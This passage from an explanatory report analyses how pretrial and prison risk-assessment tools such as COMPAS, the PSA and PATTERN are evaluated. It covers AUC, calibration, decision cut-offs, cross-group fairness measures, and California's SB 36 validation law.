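Miscalibration is usually easier to fix than a poor ranking. The Bureau of Justice Assistance suggests plotting predicted risks against observed rates. The points should fall on a 45-degree line. If they don't, a county with enough recent outcomes can replace the stated risks with the observed ones and keep the same items and weights. It can't do this if it publishes only the words "low", "medium" and "high". A judge who sees only "high" may not know whether it means a 37 percent chance of any failure or a 3.61 percent chance of a violent arrest.

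### The price implied by a cut-off

Even with accurate probabilities, a court has to decide how high a risk is high enough. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, such as detaining someone who would not have failed, and let C_FN be the cost of a missed failure. If a person's chance of failure is p, flagging that person has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and not flagging has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging costs less when

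p / (1 − p) > C_FP / C_FN

A county that flags High but not Medium has therefore implicitly weighed false positives against missed failures. The odds of failure are 0.587 in High and 0.282 in Medium, so the county is acting as though a false positive is between 0.28 and 0.59 times as bad as a missed failure. If flagging means detention, it is treating the jailing of someone who would have appeared in court and not been arrested as at most three-fifths as bad as a missed court date or an arrest. A court that thought wrongful detention was ten times as bad as a missed failure would detain only people with a risk above 91 percent.

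The same rule determines the best point on the ROC curve. With f people who fail and n who don't, the total cost of the mistakes is

n × false positive rate × C_FP + f × (1 − true positive rate) × C_FN

Lowering the cut-off slightly raises both rates. This is worth doing until the extra false positives cost as much as the extra failures caught, which happens where the slope of the curve is

(n × C_FP) / (f × C_FN)

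The slope of the county's curve is 2.35 for High, 1.13 for Medium and 0.55 for Low. If both mistakes are equally bad, flagging a group requires a slope of at least 800/200 = 4. The curve is never that steep, so the county should flag nobody, as the accuracy figures also showed.

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues print these formulas with f and n swapped. Their version gives a required slope of 0.25, which is flatter than every part of the curve, so the county would flag all 1,000 people and make 800 mistakes instead of 200. The swap doesn't affect their conclusion that every cut-off implies a judgement about how bad one kind of error is compared with the other. That conclusion applies to PATTERN, whose cut-offs the Justice Department has changed repeatedly.

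The base rate also changes how bad a missed failure must be, relative to a false positive, to justify flagging someone High. It must be at least 1.7 times as bad when 20 percent of people fail, and at least 21 times as bad when 2 percent fail. Detaining everyone in the PTRA's highest category to prevent violent arrests would imply a ratio of at least 27.

Medical researchers compare cut-offs by net benefit, which Flores and colleagues recommend when a court knows the risk at which it would act. Net benefit is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives, with each false positive weighted by the odds at that risk. At a risk of 25 percent, for example, the odds are one to three, so three false positives cancel one true positive. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 defendants in the county.

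| The court would act at a risk of | Flag nobody | Flag High | Flag Medium and High | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0 | 52 | 76 | 59 |
| 25% | 0 | 32 | 20 | −67 |
| 50% | 0 | −52 | −220 | −600 |

The tool's AUC is 0.653 whichever decision a court faces. A court that would send reminders at a risk of 15 percent should flag both upper categories, but one that would detain only at 50 percent should ignore the tool.

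### What people would trade for a month in jail

Courts rarely quantify this trade-off. The US Supreme Court allows pretrial detention when the government's interest in safety "outweighs" the defendant's interest in liberty, but the doctrine doesn't specify how to weigh them. *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, a 2022 paper by the law professors Stevenson and Mayson, tried to measure the trade-off with a survey. It asked people whether they would rather be jailed or be the victim of a crime. The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Answers were similar across race, gender and class, and regardless of whether respondents had been in jail or been victims of crime.

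Their method counts the harm of detention to everyone detained, including people who would have committed a crime. They argue that the ban on punishment before trial requires this. If detention does harm D and the crime would do harm H, detention is justified only when the chance of the crime is above D / H. By the survey's median values, a month in jail to prevent an aggravated assault would require certainty that the assault would otherwise happen. For a crime five times as harmful, the threshold would be 20 percent.

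Stevenson and Mayson conclude that no existing tool can identify people whose risk is high enough to justify detaining them to prevent violent offences. They cite a study of COMPAS in which 2.5 percent of the highest-risk group were arrested for a violent offence within a month. At that rate, a court would have to jail 40 such people for a month each to prevent one violent offence, so detention would be justified only if that offence were at least 40 times as bad as a month in jail.

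The 40-to-1 figure is based on the assumption that every violent offence leads to an arrest. If only one in four did, the figure would be ten to one. Survey answers about hypothetical assaults may also differ from what victims would say, and the survey leaves out harms to families, taxpayers and frightened neighbours. Stevenson and Mayson expect such harms from both detention and crime, and doubt they would change the main result.

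The harder objection is moral, because many people believe an arrested person's welfare should count for less than a potential victim's. Stevenson and Mayson reply that this conflicts with the presumption of innocence, but acknowledge it can seem unjust to weigh the two equally when someone has credibly threatened a particular person. Others reject the whole calculation because they believe the state should never jail a responsible adult for a crime that hasn't happened. The article deals only with crime, so its results don't apply to people detained because they might flee.

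### Hand's objection to the AUC

Every cut-off implies a judgment about how serious one kind of error is relative to the other. Because the AUC covers every cut-off, it must give some weight to each level of relative seriousness. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, worked out these weights. He imagined a user who always chooses the best cut-off for a given level, then averaged the loss from the remaining errors over many levels. When scores are calibrated probabilities, the AUC is equivalent to an average of this kind, with weights that come from the tool's own distribution of scores.

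If a court starts flagging defendants at a risk of c, it treats a false positive as a harm of c and a missed failure as a harm of 1 − c. Half of the county's defendants have a risk of 12 percent, so the AUC puts half its weight on a threshold of 12 percent.

| Risk at which the court starts flagging | Weight | Cost of mistakes per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.5 | 96 |
| 22% | 0.3 | 126 |
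| 37% | 0.2 | 126 |
| Weighted average | | 111 |

Dividing 111 by 320 (which is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 1,000) and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.653, the AUC.

A different tool would have different weights. Suppose a second tool, tested on the same people, puts 800 of them at a risk of 15 percent and 200 at 40 percent. Its AUC is 0.625, and the weights are 0.8 on a court that starts flagging at 15 percent and 0.2 on one that starts at 40 percent. Hand compares this to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on how tall each person is. The harm of wrongly detaining someone doesn't depend on which tool the county bought, so the weights shouldn't either.

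The difference can reverse a choice between tools. The first tool's mistakes do less harm if the court starts flagging defendants at a risk between 12 and 20 percent, but the second tool's do less harm if it starts between 20 and 40 percent. Outside those ranges the two are equal. A court that wanted at least a 25 percent risk before it acted should prefer the second tool to the first, despite the second's lower AUC.

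Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the problem comes from assuming the user always finds the best cut-off, which they consider too optimistic. They instead set the cut-off at the score of a randomly chosen person and treat all relative weights of the two kinds of error as equally likely. The expected loss then falls linearly as the AUC rises, by the same formula for every tool. They also point out that Hand's argument doesn't affect the AUC's meaning as a measure of ranking.

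Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, accept this derivation but find its assumption unrealistic. A randomly chosen person's score is as likely to be near the bottom of the ranking as near the top, so a policy of flagging 90 percent of people gets as much weight as one of flagging 10 percent. Doctors screening for a very rare disease would never flag 90 percent of people, and neither would a court that planned to detain those it flagged.

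Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses the same distribution for the relative harm of misses and false positives when it evaluates every tool. Hand and Anagnostopoulos recommend that researchers choose the distribution to suit the problem, and offer a default for those who don't. The default gives the most weight to a court that starts flagging defendants at the base rate. For violent arrests in the federal system, that is a risk of 1.54 percent, which implies that one missed violent arrest is about 64 times as bad as one false positive. The rarity of violent arrests is a poor reason to treat wrongful detention as less harmful, so a court would have to choose its own distribution.

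Flores and colleagues propose averaging only over the range of relative weights for false positives and false negatives that experts consider plausible. They reserve the AUC for cases where a fixed but unknown number of people will be selected. A county with limited places in a supervision programme is in that position, because it can fill them by rank without knowing anyone's exact risk. Detention decisions are different if a judge is supposed to decide each case separately, without a quota.

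### Applying a group's rate to one person

Some critics argue that a court can't apply these probabilities to an individual. Hart, Michie and Cooke made the best-known version of this argument in *Precision of actuarial risk assessment instruments* (2007). They used data on the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which sorts violent offenders into nine categories. In the fifth category, 41 of 116 people (35 percent) were violent again. Hart, Michie and Cooke gave a 95 percent interval of 27 to 44 percent for the group, but 3 to 91 percent for an individual in it. They concluded that the individual margins of error were "so high as to render the test results virtually meaningless".

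Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, explain where the second interval came from. Hart, Michie and Cooke took a standard formula for the uncertainty in a group's rate and set the group size to one. This would require observing that 35 percent of one person was violent. It also guarantees a wide interval however much data researchers collect. In the PTRA's highest category, 3.61 percent of people had a violent arrest. The formula gives an interval of 3.1 to 4.1 percent for the full group of 5,240 people, but 0 to 81 percent when the group size is set to one.

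Imrey and Dawid show that data of this kind can't provide an interval for an individual's risk. They compare two populations in which 60 percent of people reoffend. In one, every person has a 60 percent chance of reoffending. In the other, 60 percent of people are certain to reoffend and the rest never will. If a researcher samples two people at random from either population, there is a 36 percent chance that both reoffend, a 48 percent chance that one does and a 16 percent chance that neither does. Larger samples don't help, because each person has only one outcome. To tell the populations apart, a researcher would have to observe the same people repeatedly, as doctors can with migraine patients.

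The county's High category has the same ambiguity. It could be 200 people who each have a 37 percent chance of failure, or 74 who are certain to fail and 126 who are certain not to, and the validation data can't show which is closer to the truth. Better information would let a judge detain far fewer people and prevent just as many failures in the second case, but it wouldn't help in the first.

Imrey and Dawid therefore distinguish one person's individual risk from an "individualized" risk, the rate among people who share certain characteristics with that person. Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014) examines other meanings of individual risk. Risk tools provide only individualized risks, but these can still be a sensible basis for action, as they are in medicine and insurance. If someone had a 50 percent chance of attempting a murder within a week, the authorities would at least consider stepping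 in, even though they couldn't predict the outcome any better than a coin toss.

The statistical argument against using group rates fails, but Imrey and Dawid allow for other objections. A court may consider it wrong to decide a person's liberty based on how other people behaved. Two tools may put the same defendant in different categories, with no objective reason to prefer one. The judge may also know something important that the tool omits. For example, if a defendant is physically incapacitated, the rate for people with the same score but no such condition is the wrong one to use. Experiments are needed to determine whether judges' adjustments improve decisions overall, and Imrey and Dawid warn that it is easier to remember the cases where a judge's instinct proved right than those where it didn't.

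### Risk and the effect of acting on it

Even a correct probability doesn't show that detention or support would help. Jail prevents most missed court dates and new arrests while it lasts, but it could also make later offences more likely, for example if the person loses a job or a home. Suppose detaining 100 people prevents three violent arrests before trial and causes two after it. The net reduction is one arrest, but a validation that ends when the case closes would include only the three prevented arrests.

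In *Virtually no one is dangerous enough to justify jail*, Mayson argues that there should almost always be ways to prevent the harm without confinement, and that these alternatives are more likely to have lasting benefits. Testing that claim requires comparing what happens to similar people under confinement and under the alternatives. A tool could rank people perfectly by risk without providing any evidence for or against the claim.

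Assigning supervision by risk score can also send help to the wrong people. Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp favour using the PTRA to set supervision, and they cite a proposal to release people in the lowest category without conditions and supervise the others more closely as their category rises. They also warn that defendants can be jailed for breaking conditions. Limiting supervision of low-risk people avoids some of that harm, but the people most likely to fail aren't necessarily the ones supervision helps most.

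Suppose the imaginary county has 200 places in a programme that offers reminders and transport to court, with these effects:

| Risk category | Failure rate without the programme | Failure rate with it | Failures prevented by 200 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12% | 10% | 4 |
| Medium | 22% | 12% | 20 |
| High | 37% | 33% | 8 |

Giving the places to people in High would prevent eight failures, while giving them to people in Medium would prevent 20. Perhaps many people in Medium miss court because they forget the date or have no car, while people in High have problems that a text message doesn't solve. The county can't learn which group would benefit more from the tool's AUC or from accurate failure rates. It would have to offer the programme to a random selection of people in each category and compare them with the others in that category.

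## Comparing AUC across racial and other groups

Researchers also use the AUC to check whether a tool is fair across racial groups. They compute it separately for, say, Black and white defendants, and if the two values are close, they conclude that the tool is fair to both. The company behind COMPAS made this argument in 2016, as did the Justice Department in 2020 for PATTERN, its tool for federal prisoners. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues found the same practice in child welfare. A tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, estimates whether the authorities will remove a child from home. Its AUC was 0.74 for Black children and 0.77 for all others, and its developers concluded that it predicted outcomes slightly better for non-Black children.

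A within-group AUC measures how well a tool ranks members of one group, such as Black defendants, against each other. The calculation never compares a Black defendant with a white one, so comparing the two groups' AUCs can't show whether the tool scores everyone in one group too high.

### Adding a point to everyone in one group

Suppose the imaginary county has two districts, East and West, with 500 defendants each. The tool scores Low as 1, Medium as 2 and High as 3, and in every category each district has half of the county's defendants and half of its failures. The county then adds one point to the score for living in a heavily policed area, which applies to everyone in West and nobody in East.

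| Score | East: people | East: failed | West: people | West: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 150 | 33 | 250 | 30 |
| 3 | 100 | 37 | 150 | 33 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 37 |

The AUC is still 0.653 in each district, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the order. But if the county flags everyone who scores 3 or more, the false positive rate is 63/400, or 16 percent, in East and 180/400, or 45 percent, in West. Before the new item it was 16 percent in both.

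The same score also no longer corresponds to the same failure rate in East and West. A score of 2 now goes with a 22 percent failure rate in East and a 12 percent rate in West, yet the AUC for the whole county falls only from 0.653 to 0.634.

### The cross-group AUC

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proposed a measure that does compare people across groups. They call it the xAUC. It is the chance that a random person with the outcome from one group scores above a random person without the outcome from the other group. Two groups give two such figures, one in each direction, and the gap between them is the measure of disparity. In the county, with ties counting half, the results are:

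| Person who failed | Person who did not fail | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| East | East | 0.653 |
| West | West | 0.653 |
| West | East | 0.883 |
| East | West | 0.348 |

The last row covers 100 × 400 = 40,000 pairs, each matching an East defendant who failed with a West defendant who didn't. The East defendant has the higher score in 8,140 pairs, the same score in 11,589, and the lower score in the remaining 20,271, just over half. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of (8,140 + 5,794.5) / 40,000 = 0.348, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. Without the extra point, both cross-group figures would have been 0.653.

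Kallus and Zhou show that the overall AUC is an average of the four figures, weighted by each one's share of the pairs. In this example each has a quarter of the pairs, so the overall AUC is 0.634. The very high and very low cross-group figures mostly cancel out.

The same thing happens with finely graded scores. Suppose the scores follow bell curves with the same spread, the averages of people who fail and people who don't are d standard deviations apart in each group, and one group's scores are all shifted up by s. The within-group AUC is still Φ(d / √2), but the cross-group AUCs are

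Φ((d + s) / √2) and Φ((d − s) / √2)

With a within-group AUC of 0.653, a shift of half a standard deviation gives cross-group AUCs of 0.77 and 0.52.

### When calibration and equal error rates conflict

A cross-group gap doesn't prove that the scores are wrong. Suppose the county never adds the extra point, but people in West are more often in the higher categories and do fail more often.

| | East | West |
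|---|---|---|
| Low | 48 of 400 failed | 12 of 100 failed |
| Medium | 44 of 200 failed | 22 of 100 failed |
| High | 37 of 100 failed | 37 of 100 failed |
| Base rate | 18.4% | 23.7% |
| Within-group AUC | 0.643 | 0.654 |
| False positive rate if the county flags High | 11.0% | 27.5% |
| True positive rate if the county flags High | 28.7% | 52.1% |

Every category now has the same failure rate in both districts, so the tool is perfectly calibrated for each. But the false positive rate is two and a half times as high in West, and the cross-group AUCs are 0.778 and 0.508.

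The odds of failure among people scored High equal the overall odds of failure multiplied by the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate. The odds among people scored High are 0.587 in both districts, but the overall odds are 0.226 in East and 0.310 in West. The ratio must therefore be 2.60 in East and 1.89 in West, so the districts can't have both the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate.

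If two groups have different base rates and the tool makes mistakes, a high-risk label generally can't have the same predictive value, true positive rate and false positive rate in both groups. Kallus and Zhou cite two papers for results of this kind, one by Chouldechova and one by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan.

For a score with many values, the conflict is a little narrower. A calibrated score can happen to have equal error rates at one cut-off, because the people above it may be riskier on average in one group than in the other. It can't have equal error rates at every cut-off. Let p be a group's base rate, m₁ the average stated risk of the people who fail and m₀ the average stated risk of those who don't. Calibration requires that

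p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀

Equal error rates at every cut-off would give both groups the same m₁ and m₀. If the groups' base rates differ, the equation can then hold for both only if m₁ is 1 and m₀ is 0, which means the tool is never wrong.

The conflict doesn't arise when base rates are equal, so a developer can't use it to excuse a gap between groups that fail equally often, such as Black and white defendants in Colorado's pilot. In a 2023 study of the PSA in Kentucky, men and women missed court at the same rate, so the researchers could test for equal error rates directly. They found them on all five measures they tried, according to NAPSA's *Pretrial Assessments* (2024).

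Kallus and Zhou accept that calling a cross-group gap unfair involves a value judgement when base rates differ. That judgement assumes that people who didn't reoffend should face the same chance of being ranked too high, regardless of group. Someone who cares more about whether a score means the same thing for everyone would compare failure rates across groups among people with equal scores. That check would reveal the extra point in West, and the calibrated tool would pass it. But the check still assumes that recorded failures are accurate, and a base rate built on arrests partly measures where police patrol.

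### COMPAS and the Loomis decision

The best-known dispute of this kind began in May 2016, when ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants with no new arrest over two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9 percent of Black defendants and 23.5 percent of white defendants as medium or high risk.

The developer of COMPAS, then called Northpointe, replied in a report by Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan (2016). They argued that COMPAS had "accuracy equity" because its AUC was similar for Black and white defendants, and "predictive parity" because a high score was about equally likely to be right for both.

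The argument from AUC didn't refute ProPublica's criticism, because a tool can have equal AUCs within each group and still have very unequal false positive rates. The argument from predictive parity was more relevant. In ProPublica's data, about 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants had a new arrest. Among those rated medium or high risk, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants did. Because the predictive values were this close while the base rates were so different, the error rates had to differ.

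To test how large the cross-group gap could be, Kallus and Zhou fitted their own model to COMPAS data on 6,167 people instead of using the scores that officials had seen. The within-group AUC was slightly higher for Black people (0.737) than for white people (0.701). A Black person who reoffended had a higher risk score than a white person who didn't in 81 percent of pairs, but a white person who reoffended outscored a Black person who didn't in only 60 percent. A second type of model gave almost the same figures.

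Their model was well calibrated for both races, so this gap is more like the one in the calibrated county than the one in the county with an extra point. They describe Black people who didn't reoffend as "nearly indistinguishable" from white people who did, which is too strong for a figure of 60 percent.

Kallus and Zhou also tried to remove the gap by rescaling Black people's scores. This brought the cross-group AUCs to 0.724 and 0.716 and lowered the overall AUC only from 0.743 to 0.730. But two people with the same record could then have different scores because of their race, which the law on unequal treatment may forbid. They present the rescaling as an illustration, not a recommendation.

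NAPSA leaves ProPublica's work out of its review of bias studies, partly because several later papers called the analysis flawed and partly because COMPAS is proprietary. One paper it cites, by Chouldechova, shows that unequal error rates follow from unequal base rates. This weakens ProPublica's figures as evidence that the tool is biased, but they still describe what happened to people who weren't arrested again.

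Two months after ProPublica's article, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Eric Loomis's six-year prison sentence in *State v. Loomis*. The sentencing judge had mentioned Loomis's high COMPAS scores, and Loomis argued that this violated due process. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether a person could live safely in the community.

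The court also required each score to come with a written warning that the company kept its method secret, that the scores describe groups, not individuals, that nobody had yet finished validating COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.

In the Loomis case, arguments about COMPAS's accuracy relied on the AUC, as Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues note. The court didn't set a minimum AUC or choose between measures of racial fairness, and Loomis's claims didn't require it to. Loomis objected that COMPAS takes account of sex, but the court accepted the use of sex because it made the scores more accurate.

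### How federal prisons use PATTERN

The First Step Act of 2018 requires the Bureau of Prisons to assess every prisoner's risk of reoffending, which it does with a tool called PATTERN. PATTERN has separate scales for men and women. It gives each person one score for general recidivism (any arrest, excluding most traffic offences, or a return to federal custody) and one for violent recidivism (an arrest for an act of violence), then converts each score into a Minimum, Low, Medium or High category.

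The categories affect how soon people leave prison. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days, and those who stay in Minimum or Low on both scales earn 15. People in Medium or High must petition the warden before using their credits, according to GAO's *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report from Congress's audit agency.

A 24-year-old man with a moderate criminal record (4 to 6 points on the federal scale), a high-school diploma and no history of violence, drug problems or misconduct in prison scores 43 on the men's general scale, which is Medium. He gets 35 points for age and 16 for his record, less 8 for the diploma and the absence of a drug problem. Completing four programmes takes off 9 points and moves him to Low. A man of the same age with the longest type of record starts with 75 points. The largest deductions for education, drug treatment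 needs, programmes and work would bring him down to 53, which is still Medium, so he can't reach Low until he is older.

To run PATTERN, staff press a button, and software adds up points from prison records. GAO dates the tool to 2019 and says the Justice Department introduced the current version in May 2022. However, FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* reports that the department's 2025 list of AI systems describes PATTERN as "agentic" AI in use since July 2025.

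### AUC in the case for PATTERN

PATTERN's developers wrote in 2019 that they relied on the AUC "as the primary metric for evaluating predictive validity" (quoted in Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues). Their claim that PATTERN was "15% more predictive" than other tools uses a misleading percentage and also compares AUCs from different populations. Any tool will have a higher AUC in a population with a wider range of ages and criminal records.

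The Justice Department extended the argument to race in 2020, writing that "PATTERN is a neutral assessment tool, as evidenced by the nearly equal scores" for racial groups in the AUC analysis. A review published in January 2021 found errors in the tool's scoring and coding, and the department had PATTERN rebuilt. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) reports that consultants then reanalyzed the original 2019 data and found that the tool had already been overpredicting the risk of Black, Hispanic and Asian people compared with white people, which contradicted the department's claim of neutrality. The rebuilt version did not worsen or solve the problem.

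The developers first set the cut-offs using the base rate of reoffending, and the department's later reviews moved them for various reasons. In April 2022 the attorney general changed the cut-offs on the general scales, partly to reduce racial disparities, and the National Institute of Justice says the change reduced the tool's racial impact. Moving a cut-off doesn't change the AUC of the scores, so AUC, the department's main evidence of neutrality, couldn't have shown that the old cut-offs were a problem or that the new ones were better.

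By December 2021 the department had acknowledged some of this, describing the AUC in its review that year as "less useful for gauging the accuracy of a risk tool as used in practice". It also began publishing error rates and predictive values, but continued to compare AUCs by race.

### The latest revalidation

The National Institute of Justice published a revalidation of PATTERN in August 2024, which GAO still listed as the latest in January 2026. Two outside consultants, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, worked on it. It covers 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019, before PATTERN came into use, so the researchers rebuilt the scores from records. Over three years, the AUC was 0.775 for men and 0.776 for women on the general scales, and 0.770 for men and 0.745 for women on the violent scales.

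The two general scales show that groups with matching AUCs can have very different error rates. If Medium and High count as a prediction of failure, the false positive rate is 29 percent for men and 11 percent for women, and the tool misses 30 percent of the men who fail and 64 percent of the women. Men and women also have different scales, cut-offs and base rates, but these differences don't affect whether their AUCs agree.

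The next table gives results by race for men on the general scale. The last two columns come from the counts in the study's appendix.

| | AUC | Base rate | False positive rate | Failed, rated Low | Failed, rated Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.799 | 43% | 19% | 32% | 63% |
| Black | 0.753 | 50% | 41% | 30% | 55% |
| Hispanic | 0.768 | 42% | 23% | 31% | 58% |
| Native American | 0.734 | 72% | 41% | 56% | 78% |
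| Asian | 0.860 | 28% | 12% | 20% | 53% |

Black and Hispanic men have similar AUCs, but Black men's false positive rate is nearly twice as high. Black and Native American men have the same false positive rate, but at a given score, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to fail than white men, while Native American men were 12.5 points more likely to fail than white men. A Native American man rated Low was about as likely to fail as a Black man rated Medium, but on this scale only the Native American man could qualify for the extra credits.

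The differences between the AUCs are also poor evidence of unfairness. White men's scores are the most spread out, with a standard deviation of 24.5 points, compared with 19.6 for Black men and 18.7 for Native American men. One reason is age, since 29 percent of white men were over 50 but 12 percent of Black men were. The narrower spread of Black and Native American men's scores would account for some of the gap in AUC even if a given score corresponded to the same risk in every group.

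Cross-group AUCs differ much more. These figures come from the four risk categories, so they are slightly lower than the AUCs for the full scores.

| Man who failed | Man who did not fail | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| White | White | 0.77 |
| Black | Black | 0.73 |
| Black | White | 0.84 |
| White | Black | 0.63 |

Overprediction explains only part of this. If Black men in each category had failed as often as white men in the same category, the false positive rate for Black men would still have been 37 percent, compared with 19 percent for white men, because more Black men were rated Medium or High.

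On the men's violent scale, two common tests of bias give opposite results. The false positive rate is 47 percent for Black men and 29 percent for white men, which suggests that the tool is too harsh on Black men. But at the same score, Black men were 4.9 points more likely than white men to have a violent arrest, which suggests that the tool is too lenient on them. The AUCs (0.744 and 0.790) don't show which interpretation is correct.

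The National Institute of Justice gives most weight to whether a score means the same thing for each group, and says its main concern about PATTERN is that its scores do not. Overprediction had grown since the previous review for Black men and women but had fallen for Hispanic men. The Bureau of Prisons is trying to obtain reconviction records to use in place of arrests, but GAO reports that it is too soon to know whether this will work. Reconvictions also depend on whom the police arrest, so using them may not remove the differences.

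### Whether an AUC of 0.77 implies 7.5 percent error

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues make a mistake that favours PATTERN. They use its AUC of 0.77 to 0.78 for violent arrests and a base rate of 15 percent to infer that the tool is wrong about 7.5 percent of people in the average case. That figure comes from their table of average values, which assumes that every pattern of mistakes is equally likely.

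A more realistic assumption is that the scores of people with and without a violent arrest follow bell curves of equal spread. An AUC of 0.77 then means that the two averages are 1.04 standard deviations apart. The cut-off with the fewest mistakes is the score at which a person's chance of a violent arrest reaches 50 percent, which is 2.18 standard deviations above the average for people without one. Only 1.45 percent of people without a violent arrest score that high, but so do only 12.8 percent of people with one. The error rate is

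0.85 × 0.0145 + 0.15 × 0.872 = 0.143

or about 14 percent. With an AUC of 0.78 it is still 14 percent. Flagging nobody would be wrong 15 percent of the time, so the best possible cut-off hardly improves on ignoring the tool. To get the error down to 7.5 percent, the AUC would have to be about 0.95.

PATTERN's cut-offs aren't meant to minimise errors, and its actual error rate is much higher. In the 2024 revalidation, 18.9 percent of men had a violent arrest within three years.

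| Men the violent scale treats as likely to be arrested | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Medium and High, as the prisons group them | 35% |
| High only | 25% |
| Nobody | 19% |

Most of the mistakes in the top row are men who had no violent arrest. They make up 10,849 of the 12,335 wrong predictions.

### Small groups and non-significant differences

Validation studies often test whether the difference between two groups' AUCs is statistically significant and treat a non-significant result as evidence that the tool works equally well for both. If either group is small, a non-significant result may only mean that the study couldn't have detected a difference.

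Suppose a county tests its tool on 500 white and 100 Black defendants, a fifth of each group fails, and the true AUCs are 0.70 and 0.60, a large gap for a risk tool. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, the standard error of the difference is 0.08, so the observed gap would have to be about 0.16 to be statistically significant. The county would find a significant difference only about one time in four, and the rest of the time it could report that it found no evidence of bias.

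NAPSA's summary of 17 studies relies on results of this kind and lists 12 of the studies as finding no racial bias or disparity. Its entry for the PSA in Bernalillo County is "No", although it describes some racial differences there as "noteworthy" but not statistically significant. A 2016 study in Virginia found that the VPRAI's items predicted outcomes significantly better for white people than for people of colour. The difference was no longer significant after the researchers added up the items and grouped the scores into levels, and they concluded that the tool was neutral. However, grouping scores discards information, which by itself makes a difference harder to detect.

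AUCs for the smallest groups can be almost meaningless. The PATTERN revalidation included 96 Asian women, one of whom had a violent arrest. The reported AUC of 0.716 means only that she scored higher than about 72 percent of the other 95. The study's 95 percent interval of 0.618 to 0.813 is too narrow, because a different woman with a violent arrest could have had almost any score. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of 0.29 and an interval from about 0.14 to the maximum of 1. The National Institute of Justice warns readers to treat the result with caution.

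In a very large sample, differences too small to matter become statistically significant. On the men's violent scale, Hispanic men were 1.3 percentage points more likely than white men with the same score to have a violent arrest. With more than 18,000 men in the comparison, that difference was statistically significant.

For a better test, a county would first decide how large a difference in AUC matters. If it chooses 0.05, it can claim that the tool ranks people equally well in both groups only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −0.05 and 0.05. With an AUC of about 0.65 and a 20 percent failure rate, that would take at least 1,600 people in each group, even if the two observed AUCs were identical.

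## What a validation report should publish, and the dispute over it

Readers can find the errors in Colorado's validation study only because Terranova and Ward published so many of its figures. Few laws would have required them to. Even California's detailed law on testing pretrial tools and publishing the results doesn't mention AUC.

### California's SB 36

California's Senate Bill 36 applies to local public agencies that score people before trial and give the results to a court. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *California 2019 SB36 Chaptered* (2019), defines "validate" as using scientifically accepted methods to measure both how accurately and reliably a tool assesses the risks of a missed court date and of a new offence before the case ends, and any disparate effect or bias by gender, race or ethnicity. Each agency must validate its tool at least every three years, using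 its own most recent data or, if it has none, data from a similar place in California. The 2019 text set the first deadline at 1 January 2021, but California Courts now lists it as 1 July 2021.

The definition requires only measurement. The law sets no minimum for any statistic and no consequence for a poor result, so a county that properly tested its tool and found an AUC of 0.50 would have validated it under the law.

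An earlier draft included a duty to "minimize disparate impact" by age, economic circumstances and disability as well as race and gender, and it required validation every six months. The California Legislature lengthened the interval to three years, and the final text requires agencies only to measure disparities. The longer interval makes statistical sense, because a small county might record only a handful of violent arrests in six months.

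Each agency must publish its validation studies and the tool's items, scoring and weights. It can't choose a tool unless it can publish this information, which rules out commercial products with secret weights. The Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, keeps a list of the agencies that have complied. It must also publish an annual report that includes each tool's "predictive accuracy" by gender, race or ethnicity, and offence type, and how often judges depart from the tool's recommendation.

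The annual report is less informative about accuracy than the law's wording suggests. The Judicial Council of California's *SB 36* (2024) reports predictive accuracy as the share of people who came to court and the share who had no new charge. If 80 percent of women and 75 percent of men come to court, those figures don't show whether the tool ranks people well within either group. The council does list outcomes by risk score for each tool and refers readers to separate validation studies for a full analysis.

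The report also covers only 17 pilot courts, because the reporting duty depends on state funding and usable data. Five of the 17, including Los Angeles, had stopped supplying case-level records before the study period ended in December 2023. According to the Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026), all 58 of the state's trial courts now use a risk tool, and 37 use the PSA or are switching to it. A county that switches can't apply its old tool's validation to the new one.

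The California Legislature's *CA SB36* (2019) does not guarantee an outside evaluator. Its preamble states an intention that California "independently evaluate" pretrial tools, but its binding section lets an agency test its own tool or work with the Judicial Council. The council also distributes about $69 million a year to the court programmes that use the tools.

Counties largely decide for themselves how to respond to a bad validation result. The Judicial Council of California's *Bias Mitigation in Pretrial Processing* (2023) makes four general recommendations and leaves each pilot county to work out its own response, based partly on its validation results.

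### Federal guidance and newer state rules

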